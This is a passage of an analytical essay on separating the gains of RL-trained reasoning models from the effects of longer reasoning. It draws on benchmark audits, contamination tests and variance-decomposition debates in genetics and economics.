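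This correction could be too large, because a better test set-up might also have raised the trained models' scores. Chandak and colleagues compared published numbers and knew of no released versions of the trained models that they could test. Their evidence shows that the claimed gains are unreliable, but not how large the true gains are.

*Reasoning or Memorization?* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) also found that much of the apparent gain comes from adapting to the prompt template. It attributes the rest to contamination, meaning that the test problems were in the model's training data. Given the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem, Qwen2.5-Math-7B reproduced the remainder exactly for 54.6% of the problems and answered 53.6% correctly without having seen the whole question. The figures for Llama-3.1-8B were 3.8% and 2.4%. On a test released in May 2025, Qwen reproduced none of the problems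 and answered 2% correctly.

They then generated new arithmetic problems that no model could have memorised, and repeated the RL on them. Correct rewards improved the model steadily, random rewards gave no reliable improvement, and rewards for wrong answers made it worse. So RL can improve a model on problems it has not memorised, but random rewards seem to help only when the model has already memorised the test.

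A newer model isn't necessarily less contaminated by benchmark problems. Tu, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *The Hidden Costs and Measurement Gaps of Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, gave Qwen3-14B-Base 80% of each problem. It answered 58.2% of the MATH-500 problems and none of those from AIME 2025. It completed general factual questions no better than a Llama model did, so the MATH-500 result doesn't come from a general ability to complete questions.

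Contamination probably exaggerates the newer model's lead, because its training data extend to a later date and can include more published tests. It can also hide the value of longer reasoning, because a model that has memorized an answer doesn't need to reason at length to reach it.

### Testing the models again

Both Hochlehnert and colleagues and Tu and colleagues tested models that other groups had made by applying RL to DeepSeek's 1.5-billion-parameter student. DeepSeek had reported 28.9% on AIME 2024 for the student itself, and Hochlehnert and colleagues measured 28.7%. The trained models did less well than their developers had reported:

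| AIME 2024 | Originally reported | Tu and colleagues | Hochlehnert and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open-RS3 | 46.7% | 30.9% | 29.7% |
| STILL-3 | 39.3% | 31.5% | 34.7% |
| DeepScaleR | 43.1% | 38.5% | 37.0% |

With the corrections, Open-RS3's gain falls from about 18 points to one or two. DeepScaleR's falls from 14 to between 8 and 10, and Hochlehnert and colleagues found that it was the only RL-trained version of this student with solid gains across their benchmarks. The corrections can also raise a score. Tu and colleagues measured 51.6% for DAPO-Qwen-32B, whose developers had reported 50.0%.

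The gains from RL held up better when it started from pretrained models. Hochlehnert and colleagues found that three RL-trained versions of Qwen2.5-Math-7B scored between 76.5% and 79.4% on MATH-500, 12 to 15 points above the starting model. Yeo and colleagues had reported a gain of 25 points, but from a lower starting score of 52.0%.

Such scores vary partly because AIME 2024 has only 30 problems. When Hochlehnert and colleagues repeated the test with different random seeds, the standard deviation was between 5 and 15 points, and they recommend averaging at least ten runs. Changing the hardware moved one model's score by up to 8 points. Another model scored 22.2% with one testing program and 17.7% with a different one.

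*On the Methodological Pitfalls of Evaluating Base LLMs for Reasoning* (2025) describes another disadvantage for pretrained models, which learn to write plausible text whether or not it is correct. Such a model may give a wrong answer and then explain why it is wrong, as a textbook might, but the grading program records only the answer. This lowers the baseline and makes RL look more effective.

A model can also score higher by leaving fewer questions unanswered. In Tu and colleagues' factual test, Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct left 2,492 questions unanswered, while an RL-trained reasoning model of the same size left 63. On the questions both models answered, they were about equally accurate (17.4% and 17.1%). If the test scores a missing answer as wrong, every lucky guess raises the second model's score.

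Counting newly solved problems doesn't avoid these errors. Xu and colleagues tested Qwen3-8B twice on AIME problems, with 128 attempts per problem in each test and no training between the two tests. The model failed every attempt on 25 problems in the first test, then solved seven of those in the second. If it had been trained in between, those seven problems would have looked like new abilities. But chance can easily cause such a change. A model that solves a problem once in 200 attempts on average has a 53% chance of failing all of its first 128 attempts, and then a 47% chance of succeeding at least once in the next 128.

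Results also vary between training runs of the same method. For one self-training method, Xu and colleagues found that the number of problems lost for each one gained ranged from 0.55 to 1.53, depending on the random seed, so a single run could make the method look either helpful or harmful. Few researchers check for this by repeating the training. *From Reasoning to Agentic* (2026) examined 42 papers on RL and found evidence of repeated training in only one of the 15 about reasoning.

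### When a token stops being a fixed amount of work

Comparing models at equal tokens makes most sense if each token takes a known amount of computation. An ordinary transformer sends a token through each of its layers once, while a looped transformer (also called a model with recurrent depth) sends it through some layers repeatedly before writing the next token. Google researchers found in 2025 that *k* layers run *L* times can come close to an ordinary model with *k* × *L* layers on many reasoning tasks, according to 新智元's *OpenAI新Transformer火了，Astra架构首次曝光* (2026).

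A model with ten layers that writes 10,000 tokens makes 100,000 passes through a layer. If it ran the same ten layers four times for each token, it would make as many passes in 2,500 tokens. If it also scored the same for the same number of passes, its curve on a plot of accuracy against tokens would reach each score with a quarter of the tokens, but the model would use just as much computation. If the number of loops varies from token to token, no fixed conversion factor can correct the token counts.

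*What's neuralese and why is everyone so concerned about it?* (Hashim, 2026) describes a report in *The Information*, based on an anonymous source, that Astra uses recurrent depth. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, didn't deny the report but said that the depth of Astra's computation is within a factor of two of GPT-4's, which suggests that the effect is modest. His statement doesn't give the ratio of Astra's depth to GPT-5.6 Sol's, so we can't convert one model's token counts into the other's.

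Raschka doubts that looping explains why Astra reasons more briefly. The edition from 机器之心 suggests that a more capable model makes fewer mistakes and so has less to correct. GPT-5.6 Luna, for instance, needs 80% more tokens than the more capable Sol to get similar results. Better pretraining could have this effect without any change in RL or architecture. OpenAI found in November 2026 that models answering without written reasoning also become more accurate as the base model's loss falls.

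### Records that would separate the causes

The most useful record would be four scores from a single model's development: just before its RL run and just after it, each with short and long reasoning. Both versions would share the same pretraining and architecture, so neither could explain the gap on its own. A developer could publish these scores without releasing either version. The other confounds need further records:

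| Confound | What the developer would publish |
|---|---|
| Better pretraining | Each base model's loss on the same unseen text |
| Reasoning traces in the starting model | The share of traces and other model-written text in its training data, and the date the data end |
| New RL tasks or algorithm | The kinds of task, the algorithm, the token limit and the computation used, with scores and answer lengths at several points in the run |
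| New tools | Scores for the old and new models with the same tools, including token counts and full records of what they did |
| Contamination | A search of the training data for test problems, a partial-question test, and scores on problems written after the data end |
| Weak baselines | Every answer from both models, the prompts and sampling settings, the share of answers cut off or missing, and the spread over repeated tests |
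| Changing work per token | The average computation per token at each effort setting |

Some of these requests come from the audits. Tu and colleagues ask for accuracy curves at matched budgets, at least three seeds and a contamination check. Chandak and colleagues ask for the trained models and their individual answers.

Repeating the training would be the most expensive addition, and a developer is unlikely to do it for its largest model, but measuring the noise in the tests can cost almost nothing. Xu and colleagues point out that a study comparing several training methods has usually tested the untrained model once for each method, and that the differences between those test results show how large a gain can arise by chance.

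## How heritability and growth accounting divided credit

Geneticists and economists spent much of the twentieth century trying to divide an outcome between causes that interact. Geneticists asked how much of a trait comes from genes and how much from the environment, while economists asked how much of a country's growth comes from machinery and how much from technology. Both fields had formulas that produced percentages, but critics in each objected that people misinterpreted the percentages.

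### Heritability and the mix of environments

Geneticists start from variance, which measures how widely individuals in a population differ. They split the variance of a trait P into parts:

V(P) = V(G) + V(E) + V(G×E) + 2 Cov(G, E) + V(e)

V(G) is the variance of the genotypes' average values, and V(E) is the variance of the environments' average values. V(G×E), the interaction, is the variance that arises when genotypes do better or worse in some environments than the two averages would predict. The covariance term is positive if genotypes that do well tend to live in good environments. V(e) covers chance and measurement error. Broad-sense heritability is V(G) / V(P).

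Suppose two varieties of a plant grow to these heights, with no chance variation:

| | Poor soil | Rich soil |
|---|---|---|
| Variety A | 50 cm | 50 cm |
| Variety B | 40 cm | 80 cm |

Half the plants belong to each variety, and both varieties have the same share of their plants in rich soil, so the covariance is zero. If that share is a quarter, variety B averages 0.75 × 40 + 0.25 × 80 = 50 cm, the same as variety A, and V(G) is zero. Here are the results for other shares:

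| Plants in rich soil | V(G) | V(E) | V(G×E) | Total | Heritability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 0 | 75 | 75 | 150 | 0% |
| 50% | 25 | 100 | 100 | 225 | 11% |
| 75% | 100 | 75 | 75 | 250 | 40% |
| 90% | 169 | 36 | 36 | 241 | 70% |

Heritability rises from 0% to 70% although every plant responds to soil exactly as before. Lewontin (2006), in *The analysis of variance and the analysis of causes*, a reprint of a 1974 article, calls such an analysis "local" because the result depends on which genotypes and environments the population happens to contain. The rows in the table of heights, which geneticists call norms of reaction, don't depend on that mix, and Lewontin argues that they are the real object of study.

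Lewontin shows that V(E) is not the variance that would disappear if everyone had the same environment. In the plant example, the total variance is 150 when a quarter of the plants are in rich soil. Moving them all to rich soil removes every difference in environment, but the heights are then 50 and 80 cm, and the variance rises to 225.

The covariance term causes a different problem. If variety A grew only in poor soil and variety B only in rich soil, we would see plants of 50 and 80 cm and couldn't tell how much of the difference was due to soil. A before-and-after comparison of a reasoning model has the same problem, because training and reasoning length change together. In Lewontin's human example, a gene for skin pigment leads to discrimination in hiring and then to lower income. Under the variance formula, this would count as heritability of economic success.

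The dispute was also political. Shen and Feldman (2022), in *Diversity and its causes*, place Lewontin's article in a long campaign against biological determinism. In 1969 the psychologist Arthur Jensen had argued from a heritability of about 80% for IQ scores that the difference between the average scores of black and white Americans must be partly genetic. Lewontin answered, in part, that we can't predict the effect of a new environment even from a heritability of 100%. Children with the genetic disorder phenylketonuria, for example, suffer brain damage on an ordinary diet, but a special diet from birth largely prevents it.

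Lewontin allows that the analysis of variance recovers causes in one case, when the norms of reaction are parallel. The gap between genotypes is then the same in every environment, so it doesn't depend on the mix of environments. But a small interaction in one population isn't good evidence of parallel norms, because the population may cover only a narrow range of environments. Similarly, if two models are tested only between 1,000 and 2,000 tokens, a steady gap between them isn't good evidence that the gap is the same at other lengths.

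### What heritability is still good for

Lewontin accepted that variance components can predict how a population will respond to selection. Breeders predict the offspring's advantage by multiplying the parents' advantage by the narrow-sense heritability, the share of a trait's variance due to genetic effects that add up across genes. If that heritability is 0.4 and the chosen parents are 10 cm taller than average, the offspring should be about 4 cm taller than average in the same conditions. The estimate only has to hold for the breeder's own population and conditions. Lewontin thought this use had little practical importance for humans, because their culture changes far faster than their genes.

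Later defenders of heritability claim more for it. Peter Visscher, William Hill and Naomi Wray, in "Heritability in the genomics era" (2008), agree that heritability is specific to a population, but point out that it limits how well genes can predict a trait in that population. The philosopher Neven Sesardić, in *Making Sense of Heritability* (2005), argues that a result that holds for only one population is still a result about causes, and that we need evidence to determine whether interactions are strong enough to invalidate it. Northcott extends Lewontin's critique, arguing that the analysis of variance is a poor tool for measuring the strength of a cause.

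The defenders seem right about the population as it is. If most variation in a trait today follows genetic differences, that is worth knowing, and it remains true even if another population would differ. But a school or hospital can't use it to predict what an untried intervention would achieve. The same is true of a split of the gain for one Claude model on one benchmark. It describes the token counts and problems used to calculate it, and a forecaster who applies it to the next model is assuming that the norms of reaction are close to parallel.

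### How much each cause contributed

Lewontin points out that if two people each lay bricks for a wall, we can count the bricks to say how much each of them built. But if one mixes the mortar and the other lays the bricks, he argues, it would be absurd to measure their contributions by comparing the volumes of mortar and bricks.

In "Apportioning Causal Responsibility" (1988), the philosopher Elliott Sober separates two questions that sound alike: how much each cause contributed to an outcome, and which cause made more difference to it. We can answer the first in mechanics. If gravity and an electric force both act on a particle, we can calculate the acceleration due to each, and the two add up to the acceleration we observe. We have no theory that divides a plant's height this way. We can still ask how much shorter the plant would have been in poor soil, but that is the second question,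 and answering it requires naming an alternative to compare with.

Even when two plant varieties have parallel norms of reaction, the difference in their heights doesn't measure how much of either plant's height came from its genes. If variety B were always 20 cm taller than variety A, the 20 cm would be the effect of having B's genes instead of A's, and A's height depends on its genes too.

Answers to Sober's second question don't have to add up to 100%. The same is true of attributable fractions in epidemiology, which give the share of cases that would not have occurred without some exposure. In VanderWeele and Knol's lung cancer example, people exposed to both asbestos and smoking have a 4.50% risk. Removing asbestos would lower it to 0.95%, preventing 79% of cases, and removing smoking would lower it to 0.67%, preventing 85%. The two fractions sum to 164%.

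Removing both would prevent 98% of cases. The separate fractions add up to 66 points more than that because their sum counts twice the cases that either measure would have prevented. In phenylketonuria, nearly every case of brain damage requires both the gene and the diet, so each fraction is close to 100% and their sum is close to 200%. Each fraction is useful for deciding whether to remove that cause, and is misleading only if read as a share of a total.

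In the invented example with scores of 20%, 30%, 40% and 80%, removing training lowers the 80% score by 50 points, and removing long answers lowers it by 40. These losses are 63% and 50% of the score. One person could therefore correctly report that training is responsible for 63% of the trained model's success, and another that length is responsible for half.

### Solow's residual

Robert Solow's method for dividing economic growth, published in 1957, starts from a production function:

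*Y* = *A* × *F*(*K*, *L*)

*Y* is output, *K* is capital (machines and buildings), *L* is hours of labour, and *A* is the level of technology. For a small change, calculus gives the growth rate of output as

*g*(*Y*) = *g*(*A*) + (*MPK* × *K* / *Y*) × *g*(*K*) + (*MPL* × *L* / *Y*) × *g*(*L*)

*MPK* is capital's marginal product, the output that one more unit of capital adds, and *MPL* is labour's. Nobody observes marginal products directly. Solow assumed that competition makes firms pay each input its marginal product, so the first bracket is the share of national income that goes to the owners of capital, and the second is the share that goes to workers. If doubling both inputs doubles output, the two shares add up to 1. Writing α for capital's share, and subtracting the growth of labour from both sides, we get

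growth of output per hour = *g*(*A*) + α × growth of capital per hour

National statistics supply every term except *g*(*A*), which is calculated as the remainder. If output per hour grows by 2% a year, capital per hour grows by 3%, and α is one third, then capital contributes 1 percentage point of the growth and the residual, *g*(*A*), is the other 1 point.

Solow attributed seven eighths of the growth in American output per hour from 1909 to 1949 to the residual. Moses Abramovitz had found something similar a year before Solow and called the residual "some sort of measure of ignorance". In *The Search for the Sources of Growth*, Abramovitz (1993) recalls that the residual covered education, research, economies of scale and the movement of workers off farms as well as new technology. Edward Denison estimated several of these separately, which reduced the residual for 1929 to 1982 from 83%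 of the growth in labour productivity to 44%.

The restriction to small changes matters more for reasoning models than for yearly economic data. Suppose technology alone would raise output by 2% and capital alone by 1%. Together they would raise it by 3.02%, of which the interaction is only 0.02 points. If each alone would double output, together they would quadruple it. Each would then account for 100 points of the 300% gain, and the interaction would account for the other 100. Taking logarithms would remove the interaction in this case, because the two effects multiply. R1-Zero's score on AIME rose fivefold, which is a large change, and the effects of RL and length may not multiply, so taking logarithms may not remove their interaction.

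### Nelson's objection

From the 1960s on, Richard Nelson doubted that the sources of growth were independent. In *Aggregative Production Functions and Economic Growth Policy* (1967), he questions the usual assumption that education makes each hour of work more productive by a fixed factor. Much of the effect of education is to help people deal with new things. Chemical engineers make up a large part of the workforce when a chemical process is new, but once the process is familiar, the company can train less educated people to run it. Well-educated farmers likewise adopt profitable new products earlier. The return on education therefore depends on how fast new technology arrives, and a country with no new technology would get much less from its schools.

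The title of Nelson (1973), in *Recent Exercises in Growth Accounting*, goes on to ask whether the exercises are "New Understanding or Dead End?" Nelson's objection is that inputs which are complements have no separate shares. When capital, skills and technology reinforce each other, growth in one raises what the others add, so dividing the credit makes little sense. (Issues in Science and Technology's *Technology and Growth* summarises the version in an essay of 1981.)

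In an extreme case, ten drivers with ten trucks deliver ten loads, and losing one truck or one driver cuts the total to nine. By that measure, the trucks account for all ten loads, and so do the drivers. Yet adding only an eleventh truck or only an eleventh driver gains nothing. The marginal product of capital is one load when a truck is removed and zero when one is added, so there is no single value to use in Solow's formula.

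Most inputs are less rigid than this. Solow's derivation allows for complements, since the marginal product of capital can depend on the level of technology, and its arithmetic is still correct for small changes. Nelson's objection rules out the further step of saying how much a country would have grown with only one of its sources of growth. That step needs the missing cells of the table, and national accounts record only the path the economy took.

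### When technology brings the capital with it

New technology also causes investment, because a better machine is more worth buying. Growth accounts credit the resulting growth to capital. Suppose output per hour is *A* × *k*^α, where *k* is capital per hour, and people save a constant share of their income. In the long run capital grows as fast as output, so

*g*(*y*) = *g*(*A*) + α × *g*(*y*), which gives *g*(*y*) = *g*(*A*) / (1 − α)

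With α at one third and technology improving by 1% a year, output per hour grows by 1.5% a year. Standard growth accounting attributes 1 percentage point of this to technology and half a point, or a third of the growth, to capital. But if technology stopped improving, capital per hour would eventually stop growing too, and so would output per hour.

Hulten (1978) argued that growth accounting should credit this induced capital to productivity, and reported that doing so nearly doubles the importance of technical change. In *Cross-Country Variations in National Economic Growth Rates*, De Long makes a similar case for differences between countries, where investment and population growth both respond to how rich a country already is.

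Abramovitz used the idea to explain a puzzle in American history. These are estimates that Abramovitz made with Paul David and others, in percentage points of growth a year:

| | Growth of output per hour | Contribution of capital | Capital's share of growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1800–1855 | 0.42 | 0.22 | 52% |
| 1855–1890 | 1.06 | 0.70 | 66% |
| 1890–1927 | 2.01 | 0.62 | 31% |
| 1929–1966 | 2.67 | 0.56 | 21% |

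In the table, technology accounts for only 0.36 points of annual growth in the decades after 1855, but Abramovitz doesn't accept that figure at face value. Nineteenth-century technology could enter production only through a great deal of new equipment, so the accounts credited capital. In the twentieth century, technology's bias shifted towards education and research, and the accounts credited those instead. They would look like this even if technology had driven growth in both centuries.

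When training lengthens the answers, as it did for R1-Zero, RL and length are related much as invention and investment are. Ord's method credits the resulting gains to length, just as standard growth accounting credits induced investment to capital. An adjustment like Hulten's would credit them to RL instead. The standard account can be defended in the same way as Ord's, because somebody had to give up consumption to pay for the machines. Keeping capital separate suits an economist who wants to know what growth cost, but not one who wants to know what would have happened without the inventions.

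Causation can also run from investment to further technical progress. Abramovitz mentions Kenneth Arrow's idea that people learn from using new equipment. Xue and colleagues' results on unfamiliar arithmetic suggest that the token limit during RL may have a similar effect. Hulten (2009) describes later growth accounts in which capital and productivity interact and both respond to other factors. These accounts are more realistic, but they need a model of why people invest, and the shares of growth credited to capital and to productivity depend on that model.

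### Algorithms that pay off only at scale

AI researchers had the same difficulty dividing progress between better algorithms and more computation. In "Algorithmic progress in language models" (2024), Anson Ho and colleagues at Epoch AI fitted a statistical model to the scores of language models released from 2012 to 2023. They estimated that the computation needed for a given performance halved about every eight months. They used the Shapley value to divide the overall improvement, attributing 60 to 95% of it to increased computation and the rest to algorithms.

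Hans Gundlach and colleagues then questioned what the halving time measures. In "On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI" (2025), they trained small models of different designs and compared how fast each improved with computation. They mainly compared the transformer with the LSTM, the design it replaced around 2018. According to Epoch AI's newsletter, the transformer was 6.3 times as efficient in runs of 10¹⁵ arithmetic operations and 26 times as efficient in runs of 3 × 10¹⁶. The advantage therefore grows by a factor of about 2.6 with each tenfold increase in computation.

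That is an interaction, and it persists on a multiplicative scale. Moving from an LSTM at the smaller size to a transformer at the larger one is worth 780 times the original computation. The new design contributes 6.3x and the extra computation 124x if we count the design first, but the design contributes 26x and the computation 30x if we count the computation first. In logarithms, the design's share of the gain is 28% when counted first and 49% when counted second.

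The interaction can also make algorithms appear to improve when they haven't changed. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) describes a hypothetical field that switches to transformers in 2018 and then only builds bigger ones. If the transformer's advantage over the LSTM is ten times larger at 2025's scale than at 2018's, the usual method gives a further tenfold gain in algorithmic efficiency over those years, or about 39% a year.

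Gundlach and colleagues extended their curves to 10²³ operations, where the total efficiency gain exceeds 20,000x. This works out to 2.23x a year. Most of the gain came from the transformer and a 2022 correction to the balance between model size and the amount of training text, both of which become more valuable with scale. The other innovations they tested added little.

In Epoch AI's newsletter, a writer who had worked on earlier estimates accepts that nearly all of them were misleading, and that much of the measured progress could come from scaling up a handful of old ideas. But the writer doubts the extrapolation. The LSTM runs stopped below 10¹⁷ operations and the others at 10¹⁸, so the 20,000x figure depends on the curves staying straight for another five orders of magnitude. The experiments also left out better data and post-training (the stage that includes RL). And an advantage of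 scale can't explain why models kept improving during a year when training computation hardly grew. The writer's best guess for all software progress is still around 10x a year, with an 80% interval from 2x to 50x.

Data is hard to separate from algorithms in the same way. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* tries to separate them for nanochat, a small model that matches GPT-2's performance on a set of reasoning and knowledge tasks. Training nanochat costs about $73, roughly 600 times less than the $43,000 or so it cost to train GPT-2 in 2019. The post suggests 6x from cheaper hardware, 5x from better learning algorithms, 2.5x from engineering and 8x from better data. The last three are guesses chosen so that the product is exactly 600, and the post presents them as a sanity check. They also leave no room for an interaction between data and algorithms. Training nanochat on GPT-2's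 data would test the 8x, and training GPT-2's design on the new data would show whether the old algorithms benefit as much.

### The experiments that geneticists and economists could not run

Lewontin notes that nobody can measure norms of reaction for complex human traits, because the same genotype can't grow up twice. Theodosius Dobzhansky and Boris Spassky measured them in fruit flies by breeding flies with identical copies of one chromosome and recording how many larvae survived at 16.5, 21 and 25.5 °C. In Lewontin's plot of the data, many lines cross, so the genotype that survives best at one temperature often doesn't at another.

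Language models are easier to experiment on than flies because a developer can copy a model exactly, run the versions with and without RL at every token budget, and plot their accuracy. These curves are norms of reaction with tokens as the environment. The measurements can also be inexpensive. Answering 45 Mock AIME problems with 30,000 tokens each costs about $20 at Claude 3.7 Sonnet's price. Economists can't rerun the nineteenth century with the same inventions and less steel, so they infer marginal products from wages and profits. A developer can measure what RL adds at a fixed budget directly, without assuming anything about prices.

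It is still hard to get the starting model to use a large reasoning budget well, and this problem has no close counterpart in the older disputes. A plant in rich soil uses what it can without the experimenter's help, but a pretrained model often stops early.

Experiments don't answer Nelson's objection either. The interaction can be measured from all four scores, but it still belongs to both causes. Solow's restriction to small changes suggests a way around this. A developer could save the model at many points in its RL run and, for each short stretch, measure the gain from the change in the model and the gain from the change in reasoning length. The interaction over each stretch is tiny, so adding up these gains divides the whole improvement between the two causes without a rule for splitting the interaction.

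The division would depend on the route. Let *m* be the progress of training and *l* the progress of lengthening, each going from 0 to 1, and suppose accuracy in the invented example is

20 + 20*m* + 10*l* + 30*ml*

This reproduces the example's four scores. If *m* and *l* rise at the same rate, the pieces add up to 35 points for training and 25 for length, the same as the Shapley value. If length lags behind, with *l* = *m*², training and length get 30 points each. Both runs begin and end with the same models and scores. Such a division fairly describes how the gains arose in one training run, but, as with heritability, it is not a property of the causes.

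The accuracy curves don't have that weakness, but they hold only for the budgets tested. Lewontin warns that organisms often vary little across the conditions their species is used to and much more outside them. A developer who tested Zavidnyi and colleagues' trained Qwen only at 8,000 tokens would not have known that it fell behind its starting model at larger budgets.
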